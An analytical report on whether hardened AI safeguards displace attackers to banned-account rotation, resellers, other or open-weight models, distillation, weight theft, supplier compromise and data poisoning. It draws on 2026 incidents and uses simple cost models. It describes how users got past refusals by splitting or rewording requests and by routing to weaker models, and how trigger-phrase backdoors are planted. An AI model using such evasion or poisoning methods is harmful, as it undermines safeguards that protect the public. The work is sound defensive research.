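Online attackers recover quickly, but many can be deterred, particularly newcomers and people with little invested in attacking. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, on the reasonable assumption that most attackers choose victims in their own country. Both series start at 100 in June 2016, and the table gives the slope of each trend line.

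| Period | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| During the adverts | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Attacks on British targets stopped growing while growth continued in America, and the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. They probably worked by putting off people who had never used a booter and thought this was more or less legal. Attacks on British targets began to grow again within a few months of the campaign's end, so the effect depended on reaching each new group of potential customers. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

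Small practical obstacles also put people off. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid one large booter, vDOS, through PayPal switched to paying it in bitcoin, although all of them could have. Some of the others may have found a booter that still took PayPal, so the share who gave up altogether is unknown.

Each time police close a site, the operators of criminal services have more work to do, which may wear them down. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* argues that people leave cybercrime through burnout far more often than through the courts. This fits the 23 booters that never returned after December 2022. Most of them disappeared without explanation, although some of their operators may have feared arrest. The second round of seizures fits less well, since all 11 booters came back.

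Discouragement online therefore seems to last for weeks or months unless defenders keep renewing it, and it has much less effect on committed attackers. An AI company may be better placed than the police to renew it. It can ban accounts every day, whereas almost five months passed between the two rounds of booter seizures. But the people it bans may find it just as easy to open another account or use another company's model.

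## Where do people go when a hosted model refuses or bans them?

When a hosted model refuses a request, the user can reword it, open or steal another account, buy access from a reseller, try another company's model, or download an open-weight model. A company with enough money can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. These options are listed roughly in order of rising cost, although resellers have made one of the harder ones cheap.

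Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often blocked users move elsewhere. A company may notice a banned user who comes back, but it rarely learns what happened to one who left for good.

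### Rewording the request

Rewording a refused request takes little except time. The user leaves out the alarming part, presents the work as something ordinary, or splits it into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less well once the developer spread the work over smaller tasks in later sessions. Claude also refused to write a report for a user linked to China's police, who then reworded the request and obtained guidance naming ten private citizens to put under control.

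Sometimes the reworded request is milder. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist turned to claims from anonymous sources. The change would count as benign displacement if the new version no longer identified anybody.

Large organisations can reword refused requests thousands of times. One Chinese laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Even if only one in a thousand had worked, the laboratory would have found about 12.

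### New, stolen and resold accounts

A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill the key's owner. The hacktivist's requests were harder to spot because they were mixed in with the owners' requests.

People blocked from a hosted model can still reach it through resellers. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Uren describes the grey market that serves China, where Anthropic does not sell access. Suppliers open accounts in bulk and provide foreign phone numbers and local payment methods. Services called transfer stations then relay customers' requests so that they seem to come from elsewhere. When Anthropic demands proof of identity, the suppliers forge documents or recruit people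 in poorer countries to pass the check in person.

The resellers' customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and some pay 70–90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use free sign-up credits, share one subscription among several people, and sell logs of their customers' conversations to Chinese AI companies.

Some resellers charge buyers for a leading model and quietly use a cheaper one. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that did this, stole its customers' Claude credentials, and sold them to other resellers.

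The best evidence that a banned operator can return comes from a platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for research that aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to the platform, banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. Anthropic gives no figures for the platform's use before and after the ban, so the platform may still have lost customers because of it.

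### Another provider or an open-weight model

The same operator also responded to refusals by having its platform send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. It wrote a software test that failed if such a request reached Claude. The software switched providers automatically, so the scientists using the platform did not have to find another one themselves.

Blocked users can also move to a weaker model from the same company. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, entirely on Anthropic's weakest class of models, which has less strict safeguards. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards forced the researcher to use these models, and that they gave limited, mostly clerical help. The first conclusion is plausible, but Anthropic describes no failed attempts on the stronger models, and the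 researcher may have had other reasons for choosing a weaker one.

OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to someone using Claude to mass-produce political posts in Kenya. The two companies evidently faced related activity, but nothing shows whether the user came to Claude because OpenAI had banned them.

A ban can't stop someone from using an open-weight model, because they can run it on their own machines. They need suitable hardware and some skill, or a company willing to host it. There is less evidence of people moving to these models, presumably because they then disappear from the original provider's logs. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the platform ran on local models. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, and the platform kept working. A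 Chinese defence researcher also ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Neither had moved because of a ban, but both already had another model to fall back on.

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the leading hosted ones by months. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, cited the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases and said that some Chinese models already had world-leading capabilities. The gap probably depends on the task. A model that is months behind may write scam emails just as well but be much worse at planning a laboratory experiment.

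### The distillation campaigns of 2026

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models from their own larger ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the laboratories used to try to copy its skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. Thousands of variations on a prompt across hundreds of coordinated accounts looked suspicious, even when a single prompt seemed harmless.

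Anthropic said it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The laboratories bought access through proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

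Replacing accounts costs money, and how much depends on how long each one lasts:

cost per exchange = price of an account ÷ exchanges before the ban

In the February figures, each account averaged about 670 exchanges. At a hypothetical price of $5 per account, each exchange would cost less than one cent, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would require nearly $100,000 worth of accounts. If Anthropic had caught each account after a tenth as many exchanges, the accounts would have cost nearly $1 million. A large company could still pay that, but a student probably could not afford a tenfold increase.

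Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The campaigns continued after February. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of the largest such attack it had seen. According to Uren, Anthropic told American lawmakers in a letter that the attack involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges and had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The table lists its counts.

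| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
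| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The February bans did not drive DeepSeek or Moonshot away from Claude. But the counts can't show how much either company increased its efforts, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the traffic. Some of the later traffic also came from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own customers, whose requests the companies secretly passed to Claude.

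Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Zhipu wanted the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up on the model after its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

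Other laboratories found ways to rely less on their own fake accounts. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' conversations with American models. The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, bought such conversations from data vendors, which doesn't require the buyer to have an account that Anthropic could ban.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that Chinese companies spread their traffic over several providers and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. The agencies advised AI companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. An altered answer is less obvious than a ban, so the attacker has less reason to move. But the agencies said the Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect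 such countermeasures.

### Replies and doubts

Many people reacted sceptically to Anthropic's February accusations, and some charged it with double standards, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026). Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. It had not announced any lawsuits against the three laboratories.

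Alibaba had not answered a Chinese state newspaper's request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that distillation was common throughout the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

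The Chinese government gave the fullest replies to the American accusations of distillation. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its new model, Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said there was no actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some independent researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence. In September, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry had called the American agencies' warning groundless and threatened countermeasures.

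The agencies' warning contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

These disputes are mostly about whether distillation is wrong and how much it contributed to Chinese models. The ministry's replies do not address fake accounts or traffic moving after a ban, which matter more for displacement. Information about both comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which has published its conclusions without most of the underlying data. Anthropic also has a stake in the issue, since it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

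### Which cases show displacement?

The table applies the first two tests for displacement: whether the attackers or their goal stayed the same, and whether the move followed the hardening.

| Case | What blocked the user | Next move | Evidence of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Ban on the first pool of accounts | Second pool | Strong |
| Zhipu | Fable's safeguards | Older Claude model and a rival's model | Strong, with a stated motive |
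| Virology platform | Bans and refusals | New identities and other companies' models | Strong |
| Bird flu researcher | Probably filters on stronger models | Weaker Claude models | Moderate |
| Political posts in Kenya | Possibly a ban by OpenAI | Claude | Weak, since the order is unknown |
| MiniMax's redirected traffic | Nothing | Newer Claude model | None |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Nothing | Already ran on local models | None |

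MiniMax's switch within 24 hours shows how easily a distiller can change models, but it wasn't displacement. MiniMax moved because a better target had appeared. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI keys stolen from their victims to run attacks. The keys gave them free computing power, and there is no sign that a ban had forced them to look for it. The wider trade in stolen and resold access mostly shows many people trying many ways to get in.

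None of the cases passes the third test, the size of the rise elsewhere, because there are no comparable counts before and after the block and no control group. That matters less when investigators can follow a single operator, since a control group mainly helps estimate what they cannot observe. It matters a great deal for estimating total displacement, because most blocked users could still have given up despite three clear cases of determined users moving elsewhere.

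### Are safeguards pointless while open-weight models exist?

A hosted model's safeguards may limit what determined people get from it, even if nobody can keep them from reaching it. Uren predicts that the grey market will adjust to any access restriction short of an outright ban, but a customer who buys real Claude access from a reseller is still subject to Claude's refusals. A critic of safeguards could argue that anyone a hosted model refuses can download an open-weight model and get the same help, so refusals only inconvenience honest people.

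The usual reply is that a weaker or more expensive substitute still reduces harm. The earlier model of the attacker's choice shows when this is true. It had 100 attackers, of whom 80 valued the goal at 40 and 20 valued it at 100. Together they could expect 60 successes before the hardening, and each gave up if no route was worth more than 10. Now suppose the only alternative to the hardened chatbot is an open-weight model.

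| Open-weight model | Chance of success | Cost | Attackers who move | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker, hard to run | 0.3 | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| Slightly weaker, hard to run | 0.5 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Slightly weaker, easy to run | 0.5 | 8 | 100 | 50 |

In the first two rows, the safeguards prevent at least 50 of the original 60 successes, even though the open-weight model in the second row is nearly as good as the chatbot. The model in the third row is no better than the one in the second, but it is easier to run, and the safeguards prevent only 10 successes. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that open-weight models' ease of use may matter as much as their quality. They also don't account for defenders losing the ability to monitor or ban attackers who have moved.

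The behaviour of the Chinese laboratories suggests that the available substitutes were still worse in 2026. Anthropic found that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot would have had less reason to do this if it thought Kimi was just as good. However, it also saved some of the answers as training data, so quality may not have been its only motive.

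Distillation could narrow the gap. Anthropic's experiments found that distilling a leading model can help another model gain dangerous biological or cybersecurity skills, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. If someone distills Claude and publishes the new model's weights, people whom Claude refuses could get some of its ability from a model that nobody can withdraw.

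One company's refusal to write scam e-mails probably prevents little harm, because many other models can write them. Refusals matter more for difficult tasks such as expert biology, where a weaker model may give much less help. Even there, the benefit may last only until open-weight models catch up, unless defenders use the delay to prepare. An attacker who needs the best model and will not wait could try to steal its weights.

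## Do attackers turn to model weights, suppliers or data when the model is harder to trick?

Some attackers have good reasons to switch to these targets, but there is little evidence that many have. Someone who can no longer trick a hosted model could steal its weights, break in through one of the developer's suppliers, or target the training data. In 2026 criminals attacked AI suppliers several times and reached passwords, customers' data and some unfinished models. But they seem to have wanted things they could sell, and criminals attacked ordinary software projects in the same way. The AI industry's growth explains these attacks at least as well as better safeguards do.

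### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training for a fraction of the cost. The owner's filters and account bans no longer apply, and although the stolen model is still trained to refuse some requests, the thief can train it to stop refusing.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model might cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. After interviewing 32 experts and reviewing published attacks, the team listed 38 ways of getting at the weights. These include exploiting outdated software, bribing staff, finding a less protected copy of the weights, and an armed break-in. The list also includes distillation, which needs no break-in. Attackers have already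 used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets of some kind.

The report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | Typical attack | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
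| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a developer would need against it. The experts judged eight of the 38 vectors to be probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. They were estimating the chance that a single operation would succeed, so a developer that faces many attempts is in more danger than the scores suggest. If each attempt had a 10% chance and the attempts were independent, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time:

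1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The earlier model of the attacker's choice, in which a route is worth p × V − c, helps to show who would bother. Suppose that a theft costs $1 million, the upper limit for a crime syndicate, and succeeds one time in five. It then pays only for someone who values the weights at more than $5 million:

1,000,000 ÷ 0.2 = 5,000,000

A fraudster who wants scam e-mails has no reason to spend $5 million stealing a leading model's weights, because open-weight models are free to download. The fraudster would also need powerful servers to run the stolen model, since its weights can take up terabytes. But a rival developer or a government would spend far more than $5 million to train such a model itself. Weight theft can therefore replace tricking the model only for the few rich attackers who need the best one.

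Attackers trying to steal model weights could also switch methods. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a developer from the others. A company that secures its network may still have a supplier or an engineer with access to the weights.

A rival that wants to copy a model could also steal the research ideas behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to do so. These ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The thief would still have to pay for training, so stolen ideas are only a partial substitute for the finished model.

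It is hard to tell which security level the leading companies have reached. In 2024 RAND thought it was not yet feasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years. Its later report says most leading developers might already be close to the practices of the lower levels. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing, but not sophisticated insiders. This roughly covers the attackers in RAND's OC3 category other than insiders.

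Anthropic tightened its safeguards against misuse at the same time. Hardening both routes together gives attackers less reason to switch between them, but it also makes any displacement harder to measure.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider stealing the finished weights of a leading hosted model. RAND counts one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak looks like displacement, because Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A successful spy would avoid publishing the weights, so the absence of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence than it would be for cars, whose owners notice when they are gone.

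### Breaking in through a supplier

An attacker who gets hold of a software publisher's password can release a tampered version of the publisher's package, and everyone who installs it runs the attacker's code.

LiteLLM, a free package that lets software use models from many providers, was attacked through a supplier in March 2026. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), two of the company's executives, explain that LiteLLM's automated release system downloaded Trivy, a tool that scans software for security weaknesses, without specifying a version. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and it ran in an environment that also held LiteLLM's publishing passwords, so they could take the passwords and release two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

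The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they contained code that collected cloud passwords, database passwords and the keys developers use to log in to other machines, then sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* reports that the security firm CloudSEK reconstructed which organisations were exposed and counted more than 2,500. This does not prove that the attackers broke into any of them.

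One confirmed victim was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The attackers reached Mercor by tampering with a security scanner that it may never have used.

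PyTorch Lightning, a package for training AI models, was hit next. On 30 April somebody published two malicious versions 13 minutes apart. In their advisory, published in OSV as *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the maintainers said that the code seemed to harvest passwords and keys, and that they had not yet found the root cause. Snyk, a security company, thought the attacker probably held a long-lived publishing key and had uploaded the files directly. Safety, another security company, agreed in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that the attacker seemed to have used valid credentials, but found no proof of whether they came from a leaked key, a maintainer's account or an infected computer.

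The Lightning malware could also spread by itself. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, it used the stolen keys to publish malicious versions of whatever other software they gave access to. The attacker therefore does not have to choose the next victim or do any work to reach it.

A similar self-spreading attack in May began with TanStack, a collection of free tools for building user interfaces, and reached two AI laboratories. It infected a developer's device at Mistral and led to tampered versions of the company's packages, which stayed online for about three hours (Mistral, 2026). Some could not do anything because the code pointed to a missing file. Mistral said the attack had not affected its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files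 online*.

At OpenAI, the attack infected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from the code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers reached user data or intellectual property. The company had been introducing stricter controls in stages after an earlier attack on another package, and the two infected devices had not yet received them. This looks like the British steering locks, which left older cars exposed, but here the malware ran wherever it could, and nobody had moved from a protected device to an unprotected one.

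### Two break-ins at Fireworks

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. On 6 October it discovered that somebody had used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used it to reach those machines and more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

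*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Fireworks' investigation of the first break-in found it had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (secrets are passwords and keys) for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, specifies unfinished model weights. This is the nearest thing to a confirmed theft of weights in 2026, but the models belonged to Fireworks' customers and were still in training, and many were probably adaptations of open-weight models that anyone could download.

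The second break-in came 17 days after Fireworks discovered the first, and by a different route. If the same people were responsible, this could be tactical displacement, in which attackers found another way in after Fireworks blocked the first route. Fireworks has linked the first break-in to a known criminal group but has not said who was behind the second. The Chinese summary describes the two as stages of one attack, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

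The attacks on Fireworks also harmed companies that used it. Uber said that an attacker had used Fireworks' credentials to read driver's licence data (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key that opened a store of records from its AI coding agents. Some of those records contained other passwords, and the attacker used one to place a tampered copy of an extension for Anthropic's Claude Code in Cursor's online marketplace, which exposed up to 5,000 developers (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The workplace-software company Notion lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). An attacker who wants users' conversations can therefore get them from a supplier that holds them instead of tricking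 the model into revealing them.

Attackers can also go through suppliers to use models at someone else's expense. Fireworks says its break-ins are part of a wave of attacks that Google's security researchers call LLMJacking, in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that victims had fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations. Like other resold access, hijacked access replaces a banned or expensive account but does not get round the model's refusals.

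### Poisoning and stealing the data

An attacker may need very little poisoned data to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

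Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. If that share were 0.001%, an attacker would have to plant 10,000 documents in a collection of one billion, and 100,000 in a collection of ten billion. If about 250 documents are always enough, a larger collection gives the developer no extra protection.

Almost anyone can write 250 web pages, but it is hard to get a developer to collect them and to get them past its filters. RAND notes that developers often scrape training data from public sources, which gives strangers a chance to contribute, but an outsider cannot easily find out whether a particular page was included.

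Someone who wanted a model's help with forbidden work could try to poison its training data with a trigger that switches off its refusals, but this would be much harder than making it produce gibberish. The experiment used models far smaller than the leading ones, and developers train a model further after it has learned from raw text, which may remove the backdoor. The attacker would also have to wait for the next model. Poisoning is therefore a poor replacement for a fraudster whose trick has just stopped working, but it suits someone who wants to damage a model or make it unreliable.

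Stolen training data is useful mainly for copying a model or extortion. Public web data is hardly worth stealing because anyone can collect it. The expert answers that laboratories buy from firms such as Mercor are more valuable, since they are expensive to produce and reveal what the laboratories are trying to teach their models. After the Mercor breach, Meta paused its work with the firm and OpenAI investigated whether attackers had reached its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than four terabytes, but Mercor had not confirmed this.

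### What can replace a trick?

The table shows which of the three assets could serve each of four attacker goals if the developer made the hosted model much harder to trick. "Yes" means that attacking the asset is a real substitute for tricking the model.

| Goal | Steal the weights | Attack a supplier | Attack the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model for work it refuses | Yes, for a rich attacker | Mostly no, because stolen access comes with the refusals | Mostly no, because a backdoor is slow and uncertain |
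| Copy the model | Yes, completely | Yes, if the supplier holds the weights | Partly, since the thief still has to train a model |
| Sabotage the model | No, since changing a stolen copy leaves the original alone | Yes, with a tampered package | Yes, by poisoning |
| Steal users' data | Mostly no, since weights hold few private conversations | Yes | Only if the developer trains on users' conversations |

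Most people who trick a chatbot have the first goal, and that row lists the fewest substitutes. The earlier evidence on blocked users suggests they would more plausibly move to another chatbot or an open-weight model. Attackers with the other three goals have better substitutes, but refusing harmful requests does little to stop them anyway. A company that tightens its refusals should therefore expect few ordinary misusers to attack its suppliers instead.

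Safeguards against distillation may be different, because laboratories whose large-scale copying is detected and blocked still want a copy and have the money for other methods, such as buying users' conversations, as SenseTime did. They could go further and steal the weights, but that would be a serious crime, and a laboratory only months behind might not think it worth the risk.

### Did better safeguards cause the attacks?

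The first of the three tests for displacement is whether the attackers or their goal stayed the same. Nothing suggests that the people who attacked LiteLLM or Fireworks had previously tried to trick a chatbot. The malicious code in LiteLLM collected passwords and keys that any thief would want, and model weights are not on the maintainers' list of what it looked for.

LLMJacking comes closer, because its purpose is access to models. The thieves are probably ordinary criminals who have found a profitable product, but some of their customers may be buying stolen access because a company has banned them or does not serve their country. If so, the displacement is among the buyers, whose payments encourage thieves who were never blocked.

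The second test asks whether attacks rose after the hardening. Almost any attack in 2026 passes it, because AI companies had been improving their safeguards for years. Timing is useful only if attacks rose soon after a particular company made a particular change, and no such pattern is visible in these cases. The attackers also targeted software with no special connection to AI. TanStack has more than 177 million downloads a week, Trivy is a general security tool, and the business-software company SAP faced a similar attack in the same week as Lightning. OpenAI says attackers increasingly target shared software instead of any single company, which would explain why AI companies are among the victims.

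For the third test, the size of the rise, popular packages unrelated to AI would be a suitable control group. In an invented example, attackers tamper with 4 AI packages in the year before a major improvement in safeguards and 12 in the year after, while the number of other packages they tamper with rises from 40 to 100. Attacks on the other packages grew two and a half times, so without any displacement we would expect 10 AI packages in the second year. The excess of two could easily be chance, because a count that averages 10 will often fall anywhere between 7 and 13. Successful attacks on suppliers are so rare that this comparison could detect only a very large shift. It would be better to count attempts, which package registries and security companies see in much greater numbers.

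Prices might also help show whether bans drive people to buy stolen access. If they do, the price should rise in the weeks after a wave of bans as more buyers compete. If stolen access is spreading because more people have started stealing it, the price should fall. The growth of AI also brings in new buyers, so the test would only work with prices from just before and just after the bans, and resellers do not publish reliable prices.

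The most direct evidence would come from comparing the network addresses behind accounts an AI company has banned with the addresses used to break into its suppliers, where the suppliers know them. A match would show that some banned users had gone on to attack a supplier. Good attackers hide their addresses, so finding no matches would prove little. The companies would also have to share records that they normally keep private.

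## What happens to attacks when a person is taken out of the loop?

A person who does a job in a system is often the easiest part of it to attack, because an attacker can deceive, bribe or threaten them. The same person may also stop an attack by noticing that something is wrong. When a machine takes over the job, attackers can target the machine or the people who still have some control over the system. In 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts through an AI assistant that worked as a help desk. In Ukraine, drones have taken the crew out of the aircraft, and both armies now target the pilots on the ground.

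### Meta's support assistant

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a test of an AI assistant to help people recover their accounts. Meta (2026) launched it widely in March, promising that it would resolve problems from start to finish and typically respond in under five seconds. Its functions included resetting passwords. It is unclear how many support workers it replaced. Meta said at the same time that it would rely less on outside contractors, but those contractors handled harmful posts, not lost accounts.

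Krebs on Security (2026) described how the thefts worked, based on a video that hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town, asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the code let the attacker set a new password. In a video described in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the whole request took a few short sentences.

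The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. If the thefts lasted that long, they averaged about 460 accounts a day. According to The Decoder, the total is an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. Meta says it disabled the tool the day it discovered the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that users were still losing accounts on 2 June and that sellers on Telegram claimed the method still worked.

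Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that the system sent password reset links to strangers because it did not check whether the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. Meta says the assistant itself worked properly and the bug was in separate code.

If Meta's explanation is right, the attackers did not need to manipulate the AI model, because an ordinary web form that relied on the same code would also have sent the links. Meta has an interest in blaming a bug it can fix, since the alternative is that chatbots should not be resetting passwords. Under either explanation, no person was in a position to catch the mistake before the attackers got into the accounts.

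The trick did not work on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that it did, but both Meta and the hackers who posted the video say otherwise.

### Would a person have refused?

Some human support agents don't check who is asking, although The Next Web argues that one would have. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, its help-desk contractor, alleging that a criminal had phoned, asked for passwords and received them. Clorox says it had told the help desk to use an identity-checking tool, or else to ask for the caller's username and manager's name, The Record reported. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for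 a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and SecurityWeek quoted it as calling Clorox's own security "inept".

Deceiving help desks is an established method. An advisory from the FBI (2023) and partner agencies in several countries, updated in July 2025, warns that criminals pose as employees and persuade support staff to reset passwords and transfer the employee's two-factor codes to a device the criminals control. Human staff can be a greater weakness than Meta's assistant in this respect, since the Instagram thieves could not get past two-factor authentication.

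The human help desk and the assistant failed at the same task, which was to confirm that the person asking was the owner. However, people make mistakes in some cases and not in others, whereas software with a missing check fails every time until somebody repairs it. Suppose that thieves ask a human help desk for 1,000 resets a month and the staff wrongly grant one in 50. The thieves get 20 accounts a month. Now suppose that a machine takes over, and that its check works perfectly in 49 months out of 50 and fails completely in the other. With 1,000 requests every month, the thieves would get nothing for 49 months and 1,000 accounts in the fiftieth, which also averages 20 a month. But thieves who discover that every request succeeds will make many more. If they make 20,000 requests in the bad month, the average is 20 times as high:

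20,000 ÷ 50 = 400

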